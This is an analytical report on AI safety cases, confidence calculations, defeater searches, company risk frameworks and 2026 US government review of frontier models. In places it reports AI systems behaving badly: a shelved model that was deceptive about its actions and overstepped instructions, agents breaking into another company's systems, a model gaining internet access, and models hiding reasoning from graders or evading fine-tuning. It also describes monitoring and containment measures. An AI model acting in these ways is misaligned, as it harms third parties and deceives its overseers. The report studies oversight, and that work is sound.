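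The assessors also have to decide whether the two lines of evidence are independent. If they are 90% sure of this, Bloomfield and Rushby multiply 99.5% by 90% to get 89.5%, and conclude that the second line of evidence adds little when its independence is in doubt. But 89.5% is less than the 95% from testing alone, so the extra evidence appears to have made the assessors less confident. Multiplying this way gives the tests no credit if the two methods share a weakness, even though the tests would still count in that case. Including that credit would give about 99%.

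If the subclaims cover separate hazards, the new rule is to average the confidence in them, weighted by each hazard's share of the overall concern. An average can hide a serious weakness. If 19 of 20 equally weighted subclaims have 99% confidence and the other has 10%, the average is still about 95%. Patrick Graydon and Michael Holloway, researchers at NASA, raised this problem in a 2017 review of 12 methods for quantifying confidence. Bloomfield and Rushby reply that assessors using Assurance 2.0 must judge every claim to be true before they calculate anything, so they would already have rejected the weak one. This answers the objection, but assessors must then make the most important decision, whether a doubtful claim is good enough, without help from the calculation.

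Bayesian networks can represent claims that depend on each other, but analysts have to estimate more probabilities. For a claim that depends on three others, each either true or false, they need eight. A badly designed network can also give ridiculous answers. Graydon and Holloway took a published example and cut the confidence that its list of hazards was complete from 85% to 0.01%. Confidence that the system was safe fell only from 89.5% to 86.4%. Bloomfield and Rushby blame the use of a generic network instead of one designed for the particular argument.

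Graydon and Holloway found that supporters of these quantitative methods usually illustrated them with examples instead of testing them. They concluded that the methods needed more validation before anyone used them to help decide whether to put a critical system into service. In *How do practitioners gain confidence in assurance cases?* (2024), Barrett and colleagues report that 13 of the 19 practitioners they interviewed had a negative view of quantitative methods and only one had a positive view.

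### A panel of language models

Someone also has to supply the starting numbers. Barrett and colleagues tried a version of the Delphi method, in which experts make estimates separately, see a summary of everyone's answers and then revise their own. They lacked the time and access to recruit human experts, so they used 50 copies of GPT-4o-mini, a small OpenAI language model, and assigned them roles such as economist or policy analyst. The copies went through up to five rounds, stopping early if their estimates were close together. The final estimate gave more weight to copies whose answers changed least between rounds.

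Barrett and colleagues tested the panel on 100 yes-or-no questions from the forecasting website Metaculus. All of the questions dated from after the model's training data ended and had since been resolved. The panel was better calibrated than the website's human forecasters, meaning that its probabilities were closer to how often the events happened. It did better even though the humans sometimes had over six months' more information.

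But a forecaster can be well calibrated without much insight. If 40% of the events happened, a forecaster who answered 40% to every question would be perfectly calibrated, even without being able to tell likely events from unlikely ones. The panel's forecasts were also less extreme than the humans'.

Barrett and colleagues then asked the panel about eight possible defeaters in the cyber safety case. The panel put seven at 62% to 73%, including the concern that developers have an incentive not to shut systems down. It put the eighth, that models would scheme to get around fine-tuning (the extra training that evaluators use to reveal hidden abilities), at only 19%. When they repeated the procedure ten times, the estimates typically varied by 4 to 7 percentage points.

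This shows that the panel is fairly consistent, but not that it is right about safety cases. All 50 copies learned from the same data, so they could easily share a mistake. Researchers can later check the answers to forecasting questions, but there is no record of how often AI companies shut down profitable systems in an emergency. Barrett and colleagues themselves expect human experts to remain on such panels for now, perhaps with help from AI.

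### Searching for defeaters

Reviewers can also judge a safety case without calculating anything, by looking for defeaters and trying to resolve them. *Evaluating the Effectiveness of GPT-4 Turbo in Creating Defeaters for Assurance Cases* (2024) classifies defeaters by what they challenge. A rebutting defeater gives a reason to think a claim is false, for example that an outside researcher has already obtained dangerous help from Model M. An undermining defeater casts doubt on the evidence, perhaps because the evaluators tested an older version of the model. An undercutting defeater challenges the link between the evidence and the claim. For instance, if the evaluators worked only in English, their 300 failures may reveal little about requests in other languages.

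Under Assurance 2.0, a claim counts as unsupported, as does every claim above it in the tree, until the developer has dealt with every defeater, or doubt, raised against it. One serious doubt can therefore block a release, however strong the rest of the argument is. The developer can show that the doubt is mistaken, change the system or the argument, or assess the risk the doubt poses and accept it. In the seven-day argument, one defeater is that some past attacks went undetected for many weeks, and the developer could respond by making the system less able to invent new attacks. Another is that managers under pressure may ignore the shutdown procedure, and the developer could respond by giving an independent body authority over shutdowns.

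Developers are badly placed to find these doubts because they want the system to pass. Barrett and colleagues recommend that the team first attack its own argument, then give it to colleagues who did not work on it, and then to outsiders. They compare this to a trial, in which the biases of the defence and the prosecution roughly cancel out. That works only if the challengers have enough time and information, which external reviewers of AI systems often lack. But outsiders can find problems that insiders miss. In one case Barrett and colleagues cite, external reviewers discovered that a missile defence system could launch by accident. *CoDefeater* (2024) proposes using language models to suggest further defeaters, which could widen the search, though people would still have to judge the suggestions.

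### When can the search stop?

Counting resolved doubts does not show how much confidence a safety argument deserves. Some safety engineers call these doubts "defeaters" and write 9|10 when a developer has resolved nine out of ten. *How do practitioners gain confidence in assurance cases?* points out that this method does not define how much confidence each resolved defeater adds. The unresolved one might be trivial or fatal to the argument. A developer could also improve its score by listing 90 trivial doubts and resolving all of them.

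Bloomfield and Rushby set a much more demanding standard, which they call indefeasibility. The search can stop when reviewers have considered doubts so thoroughly that they are confident no remaining doubt could change the decision. This is a sensible goal, but the board still has to decide how confident to be that the reviewers have missed nothing important.

A technique that ecologists use to count animals could give a rough estimate of how many defeaters remain unfound. Suppose two teams search a safety case separately. One finds 12 serious defeaters, the other finds 10, and eight of these are the same. The second team found two-thirds of the first team's defeaters, so it probably found about two-thirds of all of them. That suggests a total of about 15, of which the teams have found 14 between them. If only two were the same, the estimated total would be 60, of which the teams would have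 found 20. The estimate will be too low if both teams tend to miss the same defeaters, so it is better evidence for continuing a search than for ending one.

New dangers are the hardest to deal with. The developer in the cyber safety case relies on monitoring because it cannot test for kinds of attack that nobody has invented yet. If a reviewer doubts that the monitoring would detect such an attack, the developer is supposed to assess the risk before accepting the doubt. Barrett and colleagues acknowledge that this may be impossible, since nobody knows what the attack would be. They suggest emphasizing resilience more and arguing that it will be sufficient, but they do not develop that argument.

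Reviewers also need to know which doubts people have already raised and why the developer dismissed them. In *Defeater Cards*, Gohar, Hunter and colleagues (2026) warn that poor records make it easier to manipulate audits and create false confidence. They used 46 papers to derive 16 requirements for a standard record, or card. A card records who raised a doubt, which version of the system it concerns, how the developer responded and what risk remains. A card for the claim that a drone can fly safely in the current wind might record the doubt that the wind is stronger higher up. Gohar and colleagues applied the cards to two systems but have not yet tested them with users, so it is unclear whether the cards help reviewers find mistakes.

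### Is a safety case the right kind of argument?

Some critics think that making a safety case encourages bias. The software safety engineer Nancy Leveson argued in *The Use of Safety Cases in Certification and Regulation* (2011) that people who have to show that a system is safe will look for evidence that it is and overlook evidence that it isn't. She wanted engineers to try instead to show that the system is unsafe.

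In 2006 a British Nimrod surveillance aircraft caught fire over Afghanistan, and all 14 people on board died. An official review found that the people who prepared its safety case had assumed the aircraft was safe because it had flown for 30 years, and had missed the hazard that destroyed it. Searching for defeaters partly answers Leveson's criticism, because it makes someone responsible for looking for faults. But the developer still writes the argument and decides what the challengers see.

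Safety engineers have a different complaint about AI safety cases. In *Clear, Compelling Arguments*, Feakins, Habli and Morgan (2026) argue that AI researchers have borrowed the reputation of safety cases without adopting much of the practice behind it. In established industries, engineers start the safety case when they begin designing a system and update it until the system is retired. AI safety cases mostly concern the moment of release, when developers argue that a finished model is safe because tests found nothing wrong. Feakins and colleagues argue that aircraft are safe because of decisions engineers made throughout development, not because test planes don't crash.

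Bloomfield and Rushby explain that if a system has run for 1,000 hours without failing and nobody knows anything else about it, there is only about a 50% chance that it will run for another 1,000 without failing. But if engineers had good reason beforehand to be 95% sure that it contained no critical faults, they could expect it to run for about another 10,000 hours without failing.

Feakins and colleagues illustrate their approach with a model that might help someone make a chemical or biological weapon. The developer would record how it limited dangerous material in the training data, how it trained the model to refuse requests, what further safeguards it added and what risk remained after each stage. They warn that without this kind of work, a safety case can become "paper safety", a bureaucratic exercise that merely approves a decision already made. They find a similar concern in criticism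 by Ryan Greenblatt, an AI safety researcher who thinks safety cases harm people's reasoning and that developers should concentrate on collecting evidence.

This is a strong criticism of safety cases that developers write only at the end. But better records of development may not give AI developers the confidence that aircraft engineers have. Bloomfield and Rushby say that justified confidence requires a near-complete understanding of how a system works. They wrote their framework mainly for conventional systems that engineers design deliberately. Nobody understands a large language model that well. A developer can document every training decision and still be unable to explain why the model behaves as it does.

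Barrett and colleagues defend the exercise but accept that its final number is unreliable. They recommend using the calculations mainly for comparisons, such as deciding which doubts to investigate first. In their seven-day argument, they assumed that resolving the doubt about detection would raise confidence in the detection evidence from 0.6 to 0.85. Overall confidence would then rise from 0.17 to 0.25. Resolving the doubt about shutdowns would raise overall confidence only to 0.20, and even complete certainty about the shutdown evidence would raise it only to 0.22. A developer could therefore reasonably start with detection.

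Barrett and colleagues also argue that the process improves a safety case because developers have to state their assumptions and look for reasons to doubt them. This is plausible, but they worked on only one small argument and did not compare it with one improved without numbers. Much of the benefit may come from looking for reasons for doubt, which does not require numbers.

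## What standard of evidence do AI companies apply to their own models?

OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind have each published a framework for managing severe risks from their models. The frameworks list abilities that require stronger safeguards, but they do not specify an acceptable probability of disaster or how sure the company must be that its safeguards work. Outsiders have to infer the standard of evidence from the frameworks' wording and from what the companies did when a model came close to having one of the listed abilities.

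### Three frameworks

| | OpenAI | Anthropic | Google DeepMind |
|---|---|---|---|
| What triggers stronger safeguards | High or Critical capability | Capability thresholds, with regular reports on overall risk | A Critical Capability Level |
| What staff must show | That safeguards "sufficiently minimize" the risk of severe harm | A "strong argument" about the risks | An adequate safety case |
| Who reviews it | An internal Safety Advisory Group | Company staff, and outsiders for some reports | A company governance body |
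| Who decides | Company leadership, with oversight from a board committee | Executives, with veto points for the board and a trust | A company governance body |
| Probability or confidence stated | None | Words such as "unlikely" | None |

OpenAI's *Our updated Preparedness Framework* (2025) covers biological and chemical weapons, cybersecurity and AI self-improvement. High capability means that a model could amplify existing routes to severe harm, and Critical capability means that it could open unprecedented ones. A High model needs adequate safeguards before deployment, and a Critical one needs them during development too. According to the biology definitions quoted in METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025), a model is High if it gives novices meaningful help in creating a known threat, compared with the tools available in 2021. It is Critical if, for example, it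 enables an expert to develop a highly dangerous new threat. The fixed 2021 baseline is a strength because it avoids the upward creep that comes from comparing each model only with the last one.

OpenAI's staff write one report on whether a model has crossed a threshold and another on how well its safeguards work. The Safety Advisory Group reads both and makes a recommendation. Under the *Preparedness Framework*, leadership can reject that recommendation, so the group can advise against a release if it finds the evidence too weak, but cannot stop it. The board's safety committee can delay a release until the model meets safety criteria, according to Tweakers' *OpenAI versterkt toezicht met interne commissie die AI-releases kan blokkeren*. In May 2026 OpenAI published a second framework to show how it complies with European and Californian law, but it calls the Preparedness Framework the foundation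 of its approach (OpenAI, 2026).

Google DeepMind's biological threshold is closer to a limit on risk. In version 3.0 of its framework, which METR quotes, a model reaches the threshold if it gives attackers with low to medium resources enough help to cause additional expected harm "at severe scale", compared with a world without generative AI. Expected harm combines how likely an event is with how bad it would be, but the definition gives no figure for either. When Google DeepMind announced that version in September 2025, it said it reviews a safety case before launching a model that has reached a relevant threshold. Some models that could speed up AI research also need a review before large-scale internal use.

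Anthropic has changed its framework the most. Its *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.0* (2026) introduced Risk Reports, in which the company sets out the threats, the evidence and its safeguards every three to six months. The AI newsletter thezvi, in *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, says the policy's basic principles are flexibility and a "strong argument", and notes that Anthropic can change the contents at any time. Anthropic has done so several times. According to the company, an April revision let the Long-Term Benefit Trust, which helps choose the company's directors, request outside review of a Risk Report and approve the reviewers. *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026) took effect in July.

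Anthropic's *Risk Report* (August 2026) is organised much like a safety case. One of its main claims is that severe hidden misalignment, where a model consistently pursues aims its developer did not intend, is "very unlikely". Four subclaims support this, two rating the problem "unlikely" and two "somewhat unlikely". The main claim is therefore stronger than any of the subclaims. That is legitimate if the four lines of evidence would fail for different reasons, but they all concern models that one company trained and tested, so a single blind spot could affect several of the four.

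### Doubt about the danger and doubt about the safeguards

OpenAI adds safeguards when it "cannot rule out" that a model has a dangerous ability, which puts the burden of proof on the developer. For example, it would add them if evaluators thought there was a 20% chance that the model could seriously help an attacker. If people who suspected danger had to prove it instead, the company could release the same model without safeguards, because the model probably lacks the ability.

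Testing cannot completely rule out an ability. A model that fails all 300 attempts at a task could still have a 1% success rate. A company that says it has ruled out an ability must therefore accept some level of doubt, and OpenAI does not say whether its level is 5% or 1 in 1,000.

"Sufficiently minimize" is the standard for the next question, whether the safeguards are good enough. The burden is still formally on the developer, since a model should not be released until someone judges that its safeguards meet the standard. But the phrase leaves the level of proof to the reviewer. Suppose safeguards would cut the number of dangerous answers from 10,000 a month to 100. One reviewer might approve the release because the safeguards stop 99% of them, another might refuse because 100 is too many, and both would be following the rule. *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework*, a post on the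 blog ailabwatch, objected that the sections on safeguards generally give no level of assurance, so the framework "isn't much of a commitment".

OpenAI's leadership interprets the company's own phrase. The British nuclear duty to reduce risk as far as reasonably practicable sounds just as vague, but courts interpret it, and their interpretation binds operators that disagree.

A company gives up little by admitting that a model might be dangerous if the admission only leads to a second test that the company judges itself. The admission is still useful because it makes staff build safeguards before anyone has proved that they are necessary. But it becomes less informative as models improve. *OpenAI: Planning as Though New AI Models Can Pose ‘High’ Risk* (Coulton, 2025) reports that by December 2025 OpenAI was already assuming that new models could pose a "high" risk. Once every new model is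 treated as above the threshold, the threshold no longer distinguishes between them, and everything depends on the judgement about safeguards.

### GPT-6 Astra, from doubt to release

On 7 August 2026 OpenAI announced that it could not rule out Critical cyber capabilities in Astra, an unreleased model. OpenAI's *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026) based this on a few days of internal evaluations and on expert assessments. The company acted without waiting to confirm the result. It extended live monitoring to all work in which Astra used tools, and paused many Astra projects until it could move them to more secure systems, as Help Net Security's *OpenAI puts major frontier AI training run on hold over cyber risks* describes. The monitoring added an estimated 20% to the computing power needed to run the models it covered.

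OpenAI applied the same burden of proof to individual alerts. If an alert suggested that a model had probably crossed a critical security boundary, staff had 30 minutes to establish that it was a false alarm, and were supposed to pause the activity if they could not. This rule is clearer than "cannot rule out" because it specifies what happens when the time runs out.

In *Path to Astra*, posted on 1 September, OpenAI described Astra as its first model at the Critical cyber level. It began releasing the model two days later. The general version refuses advanced hacking requests, and only a small group of testers can use the model's full cyber abilities. OpenAI's *Safety Systems* lists a safety overview of Astra that covers safeguards against misuse, expanded monitoring and remaining challenges.

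OpenAI released Astra 27 days after suspecting the model was dangerous, even though it had grown more certain of the danger by then. The framework permits this because a Critical rating requires safeguards rather than a ban. Restricting the cyber features also reduces the risk but doesn't change what the model can do. The release therefore depended on whether the model's refusals would hold up against determined attackers, and OpenAI's own leadership judged that they would. Reviewers would learn more from how the company tested those refusals than from the Critical label.

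OpenAI was also rewriting its framework at the time. According to the Free Press Journal's *OpenAI To Rewrite Preparedness Framework, Pauses Frontier RL Training*, the company said its models were approaching or crossing thresholds first outlined in a document much of which dated from 2023. The new version is supposed to combine the safeguards for training and deployment, but OpenAI does not appear to have published it by early December 2026. It is sensible to revise rules that no longer fit the technology, but doing so while a model sits at the highest threshold creates a temptation to write rules that the model can pass. The changes would be easier to trust if OpenAI published them before applying them.

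### GPT-6.1 Astra and Mythos 5

OpenAI shelved GPT-6.1 Astra, the successor to GPT-6 Astra, later in September because it did worse than its predecessor on tests of conduct. According to thezvi, OpenAI's Saachi Jain told the Wall Street Journal that the new model overstepped its instructions and was more deceptive, in that it did not always tell users the truth about what it had done.

OpenAI sets capability thresholds in three areas, and neither deception nor overstepping is among them, so a review that only looked at those thresholds could have missed both. The important comparison was with the previous model. A director with no technical training can understand and apply a rule that a new model should not behave worse than the old one. But the rule's strictness depends on how well the old model behaved, and it would allow a successor that was equally deceptive and much more capable.

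Sam Altman described the decision not to release the model as part of the normal course of business, since users would not have liked the model. That makes the decision weaker evidence of how strict OpenAI's standard is, because the company gave up a product that customers might have complained about, and it hopes to train the same underlying model further for later releases. Withholding a model that customers badly wanted but the safety team did not trust would be stronger evidence.

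Anthropic judged Mythos 5 against a threshold called CB-2, which covers help with novel chemical or biological weapons. In its June 2026 system card for Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5, the company said that without safeguards Mythos 5 "can significantly uplift well-resourced threat actors", but that it had not crossed CB-2. Both statements can be true, because a model might save an expert team months of work on a known weapon without enabling the team to invent a new one. A director who heard only that Mythos 5 was below the threshold could badly underestimate what it could do.

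Anthropic's earlier definition would have made the judgement harder. In version 2.2 of its policy, which METR quotes, the higher of two weapons thresholds covered substantial help to moderately resourced state programmes. A model could provide that help by designing a novel weapon, but also by substantially speeding up existing work. Significant help to well-resourced attackers sounds close to this, though a company could argue that "significant" and "substantial" mean different things. Anthropic's August Risk Report lists an updated threshold for novel weapons among its recent changes, so anyone comparing two Anthropic models needs to check that the company used the same definition for both.

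The result also depends on whether evaluators have to show that a model has crossed CB-2 or rule it out. Under the first standard, any remaining doubt favours the model. Under the second, strong performance in helping experts is a reason to treat the model as over the limit. TuttoTech's *Anthropic ridimensiona la propria politica di sicurezza* (2026) reports that Anthropic had explained four months earlier that the available biological tests could neither exclude a high risk nor prove one.

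### Making the case before training continues

A model can do damage before anyone decides whether to release it. In July 2026 OpenAI's agents broke into another company's systems during a test. Two months later, OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* proposed requiring structured safety documentation before developers continue any frontier run of reinforcement learning, the stage of training that rewards a model for completing tasks.

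The proposal covers technical safeguards, how a company runs training, and how it investigates a model's misbehaviour. Developers would check training tasks for loopholes, because a model that earns rewards by cheating learns to cheat. They would keep automated graders from seeing a model's written reasoning, since a model graded on its reasoning may learn to make it look innocent. They would also measure how often a model recognises that it is being tested, and set a level at which they would not proceed further. They would store records of the model's actions where nobody could edit them. Before a run, staff would imagine what could go wrong and record their objections, and the research lead, the head of safety and the chief scientist would all have to approve the run.

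This puts the burden on the team that wants to continue training, which is stricter than letting a run continue until someone finds a reason to stop it. The proposal does not specify how strong the documentation has to be. OpenAI accepts that it cannot yet match the rigour of aviation or nuclear power, because each new level of capability brings complexity that nobody designed. The Indian Express points out that the guidelines apply only to reinforcement learning, not to how the company or the public uses the models.

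The security researcher Sean Heelan thought OpenAI still had the burden of proof backwards. In comments that thezvi quotes, he described its position as being that the training must happen and the company will try to minimise incidents. He thought training should happen only if the company could guarantee not to interfere with other people's systems. Thezvi replied that some expected damage may be acceptable if the worst outcome is small enough for OpenAI to pay for, and it does pay, but not if the damage has no upper limit. This is the better position, since a literal guarantee would rule out nearly all training, but it requires someone to show that the damage has a limit, which is difficult.

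Thezvi would also add the board and technical staff to the list of people who can block a run, and count an attempt at misbehaviour as an incident even if a safeguard stopped it. Counting attempts is sensible because a blocked attempt is as good evidence of what a model tends to do as a successful one. A company that counts only successful attempts could conclude that a model is trustworthy when it was the safeguards that stopped the misbehaviour.

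On 18 November OpenAI described which protections it relies on at each stage from research to outside release, and its reviewers need different evidence at each one. During training, OpenAI assumes that it cannot yet rely on a model to behave well, so it cuts the model off from the live internet and monitors it. The important evidence at this stage is whether the barriers hold, which OpenAI tests by having teams of its strongest models try to break out. Once employees start to use a model, they may connect it to the internet, internal messages and the company's code, so evidence about how it behaves matters much more.

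OpenAI gives precise figures for how it responds to problems with its models, but none for how likely its barriers are to fail. According to IT之家's *OpenAI 自曝模型失控险情*, it can stop research models from producing output within 35 seconds of an order, and it halted training and evaluation of its most capable models for 11 days after one gained limited internet access in September. Reviewers still judge whether the combined protections are "sufficient" for the model's abilities and access. OpenAI also writes that its decisions "may be reviewed" with the Safety Advisory Group. If this means that some models move to the next stage without the group seeing the evidence, the new process has a gap that a board should ask about. ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms* reports that OpenAI has also signed agreements with four outside assessors.

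### What Anthropic changed about pausing

Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 2.2* (2025) publicly committed the company not to train or deploy models capable of catastrophic harm unless safeguards kept the risk below acceptable levels. If Anthropic could not provide the safeguards, it had to stop. Version 3.0 removed this automatic pause in February 2026. The Indian Express' *Anthropic revises AI safety pledge as competition heats up* reported that Anthropic would no longer stop developing a dangerous model if a competitor had already released a comparable or better one. A METR survey of 12 companies' policies in December 2025 had found that eight, including Anthropic's, set conditions for halting development.

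Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief scientist, argued that if the company stopped while others continued, the least careful developers would set the pace and the world could become less safe. Anthropic also cited the lack of federal regulation and the difficulty of telling when a model had crossed a threshold. Its new policy separates what it plans to do alone from what it thinks the whole industry should do.

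The difficulty of measurement does not by itself justify the change, because Anthropic could have kept the duty to pause and counted doubt against the model. The company might then have had to stop on a mere suspicion while its rivals carried on, so the case for the change rests mainly on competition. That argument is serious, because if an equally dangerous model is already on sale, a second one probably adds less risk than the first did. But the company that wants to continue also judges whether the rival's model is comparable, and if every developer adopted the same rule, one careless release would end the duty to stop for all the others.

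OpenAI also allows itself to adjust its requirements if a rival releases a high-risk system without comparable safeguards, but it sets more conditions. It must first confirm that the risks have really changed and publicly announce the adjustment. It must also judge that the adjustment does not meaningfully increase the overall risk, and keep its own safeguards more protective than the rival's. The public announcement is probably the most useful condition, because outsiders can check whether it happened.

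Holden Karnofsky, who argued for the new policy inside Anthropic, thinks that making specific commitments was a mistake and that ambitious goals work better. In a companion post, thezvi credits the company for announcing the change before breaking its old rule, but argues that it still broke promises people had relied on, which will make it harder for companies and governments to trust each other's commitments. TuttoTech reports a worry that risk could now rise gradually without ever setting off an alarm. Peter Wildeford, whom thezvi also cites, proposed judging the policy by whether Anthropic follows the rules it recommends to the industry even while it is ahead. If it does not, he says, its experiment in governing itself has largely failed.

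Scripps News reports that Anthropic paused general releases in November 2026 so that its safety and security measures could catch up. Karnofsky's side can fairly point out that the company did not need the old rule to do this. But the critics' complaint was about reliability, and a company can end a voluntary pause whenever it chooses.

### A standards body run by the industry

A common standard would weaken the argument that careful companies lose out to careless ones. OpenAI said on 15 September 2026 that it was working with Anthropic and Google on a standards body, according to The Straits Times' *OpenAI, Anthropic and Google are working to create an AI standards body* (2026). What follows comes from unnamed sources. The Information's *Google, OpenAI and Anthropic AI Safety Group Takes Shape* reported nine days later that the companies hoped to launch the body by the end of the year or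 early in 2027, without government oversight. Its provisional name is the Standards Authority for Frontier AI.

According to 李's Chinese account of that report, *报道：谷歌、OpenAI和Anthropic推进成立AI安全组织，最早今年年底启动*, the body would support outside testing before release, set rules for reporting incidents and accredit auditors. It would also work out how companies should carry out their existing promises. This could be its most valuable job, because a phrase such as "sufficiently minimize" would then mean the same thing at each company. The planners had not decided whether the body should test models itself or which companies would have to take part. They did not expect to include Meta or many developers of openly available models in the first round, and some people in the industry feared that the standards would shut out smaller competitors.

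In July, Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind proposed a body with US government backing and compared it to the Financial Industry Regulatory Authority, which oversees American brokers. ETV Bharat's *Google, OpenAI And Anthropic May Launch AI Safety Body By Early 2027* (2026) describes his proposal and reports that Meta's chief executive, Mark Zuckerberg, has rejected industry-wide coordination on safety standards. American law requires most brokers who deal with the public to join the authority, and a federal agency supervises it. A purely voluntary AI body would have neither compulsory membership nor federal supervision, and a company could leave as soon as a standard became inconvenient.

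OpenAI has since suggested what a shared standard might contain. Developers would agree on a series of capability limits and would have to show that they had adequate safeguards before exceeding each one. The first check would assess how well people can monitor a model. *OpenAI proposes shared safety checks before labs build more capable AI* (2026) notes that the proposal does not specify where the first limit should be or what a developer would have to show to pass.

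## What standard of evidence do governments require?

The companies' frameworks leave open the highest acceptable probability of a disaster and how sure a developer must be that its model stays below it. A legislature could set both, but by early December 2026 none of the United States, the European Union and Britain had done so for advanced AI models. Their rules differ mainly in what evidence developers must hand over, who judges it, and whether anyone can act if the evidence is poor.

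### Executive Order 14409

President Trump signed Executive Order 14409, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (Federal Register, 2026), on 2 June 2026. It requires federal agencies to build classified tests of how well AI models can attack computer systems. The director of the National Security Agency (NSA), the government's electronic intelligence service, consults other officials and decides how capable a model must be to count as a "covered frontier model".

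Developers can then give the government access to such a model for up to 30 days before they release it to "other trusted partners", such as companies that run critical infrastructure. The developer and the government choose these partners together. All of this is voluntary, and the order expressly rules out using it to create a compulsory licence.

The NSA's threshold determines only which models officials examine, not which are safe to release. If officials find on the tenth day that a covered model can break into hospital computers, the order does not oblige the developer to fix the problem or postpone the release. If they have found nothing conclusive by the thirtieth day, the developer can go ahead with the release. The burden of proof is therefore on the government, and it is heavier than under the American drug law of 1938, which also set a time limit but let the regulator refuse a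 drug.

Thirty days is also a maximum, so a developer could offer five. The Congressional Research Service's *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (2026) warns that the scheme could leave gaps if major developers decline to take part, if the definition of a covered model is narrow, or if the review is too short to find the risks. The tests cover only cyber abilities, so a model that was poor at hacking would not qualify, even if it could help someone make a biological weapon or deceived its users.

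### Two decisions in the summer of 2026

Officials made two important decisions before this framework was ready, the first of them on OpenAI's GPT-5.6. Two White House offices, one for cyber policy and one for science and technology, asked OpenAI to limit the model's release, according to Axios' *Trump administration asks OpenAI to limit next model release* (2026). On 26 June OpenAI opened a preview to about 20 government-approved companies. The Commerce Department's testing centre ran further tests, and OpenAI sent technical experts to Washington to answer officials' questions, as Hindustan Times' *Trump administration approves OpenAI's GPT-5.6 rollout after safety testing* describes. The administration cleared the model on 7 July, and OpenAI made it generally available two days later.

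Neither OpenAI nor the government published which test results would have led to a refusal, and it is unclear who had the burden of proof. According to OpenAI, as reported in Axios' *OpenAI releases powerful new GPT-5.6 model under restrictions* (2026), the government supported a broad launch unless the extra testing raised concerns. If so, inconclusive tests would have counted in OpenAI's favour. But the limits stayed in place until officials gave their approval, which suggests that inconclusive tests would have counted against the company. Because the tests apparently satisfied everyone, the case did not show which rule applied.

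The second was the compulsory June order that led Anthropic to withdraw Fable 5 and Mythos 5. Ten days after Trump signed his executive order, the Commerce Department placed the models under export controls, which restrict the supply of sensitive technology to foreigners. *Anthropic restores Claude Fable 5 & Mythos 5 access* (Mitchell, 2026) reports that the department was concerned about the models' cybersecurity safeguards. Anthropic shut out American users too because it could not verify nationality in real time. The law firm Greenberg Traurig points out that such controls can also affect a company whose foreign employees use the model, or whose software sends it requests automatically.

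Fable 5 returned on 1 July. Howard Lutnick, the commerce secretary, said that the government had worked with Anthropic to ensure the model's "alignment" with American interests, according to Fortune (2026). He could have meant alignment in the AI researchers' sense, improved safeguards, or something more political. Another developer could not learn from his explanation what evidence it would need to get a suspended model back.

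The Fable case makes the framework look less voluntary, because a developer that refuses to show officials a new model now knows that the Commerce Department can still take the model off the market. This threat may persuade more developers to cooperate, which would help with the first gap that the Congressional Research Service identified. But the department would be using a law about foreign access to settle a question about safety, and it has not stated a standard for imposing or lifting the controls.

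### Should the framework be secret?

The White House said on 3 August that it had completed the framework on time, but would not reveal its contents, according to Axios' *White House finalizes AI framework behind closed doors* (2026). Officials went through it with selected companies the next day. Axios' *White House plans to keep AI framework under wraps* (2026) reported that they had no plans to publish it and that uninvited companies did not know what it contained. The framework was still unpublished on 10 September, according to CBS News' *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden* (2026), and the White House does not appear to have released it by early December.

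There are good reasons to keep the tests themselves secret. Publishing them could spoil them, as happened with some programming benchmarks. The NSA's hacking tasks might also reveal which software weaknesses the agency knows about, and a public ranking of models by hacking ability would help criminals. Gizmodo, citing the Wall Street Journal, links a government directive to the testing centre with growing concern that models such as Anthropic's Mythos could assist cyber-attacks or the development of biological weapons.

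The case for secrecy is much weaker for the rest of the framework, including how developers hand over a model and how officials keep it confidential. The order requires a classified benchmarking process, but it doesn't classify the framework or require anyone to publish it. The government could keep every benchmark question secret and still announce who decides, how long they have, what kind of result would worry them and what a developer can do if it disagrees. Driving examiners similarly publish the skills they test without revealing the route.

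Secrecy also favours the companies that have seen the rules. *A secret AI review framework is an incumbent advantage* (Stan, 2026) reports that a coalition of left-wing and right-wing groups wants the framework published, and that the preview largely left out developers of open-source models. Small developers cannot prepare evidence for a review if they do not know its requirements. Congress and the public also cannot check whether officials treat some companies more leniently than others.

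In the Federation of American Scientists' *Towards Evidence-Based Frontier AI Safety* (2026), Mingyan Liu makes a different objection, that the NSA's director both sets the standard and decides whether a model meets it. The director is therefore also the person best placed to notice if the threshold is badly chosen. The order requires the director to consult other officials but not to get their agreement, and nobody outside the government can check the result.

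Liu proposes that the Defense Department appoint research centres such as MIT Lincoln Laboratory as independent assessors. The federal government already funds these centres, which have secure buildings and staff with cybersecurity experience. They don't depend on money from AI developers, so they have no stake in whether a model counts as covered. Officials with security clearance would still make the final decision. Liu also wants the National Institute of Standards and Technology, a civilian agency, to publish criteria for trusted partners, because the order has none.

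This plan would let a second group of experts see the classified evidence without publishing it, which answers the main argument for secrecy. But the Defense Department, which includes the NSA, would appoint the assessors and already pays many of them. They would be independent of OpenAI and Anthropic but less clearly independent of the official whose work they were checking. Congress could reduce this problem by having another body appoint them, or by requiring them to report disagreements to a congressional committee.

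### The testing centre and the White House accord

The Commerce Department's testing centre is now called the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI). The Associated Press' *Staff at U.S. Center for AI Safety* (2026) reports that it has no permanent leader and has stopped publishing its research. One director lost the job within days of getting it in April, and the next resigned after a few months. The centre receives $10 million a year, about an eighth of what its British counterpart gets.

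The Associated Press cites two unnamed former officials who said the government had asked CAISSI's staff to report informally to a White House office. Critics fear that political appointees could soften the centre's findings to please the industry. Others think that being closer to the president could bring it more money and influence. Both could be right, but as long as the centre publishes nothing, outsiders can't tell whether anyone has altered its findings.

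Testing is also getting harder. Sayash Kapoor, a computer scientist, told the Associated Press that there is still no standard way to test AI agents, which are systems that carry out long tasks by themselves. Evaluators who check only whether an agent booked the right flight may miss a serious mistake it made on the way. A government could therefore set a strict standard of proof that no existing test is good enough to meet.

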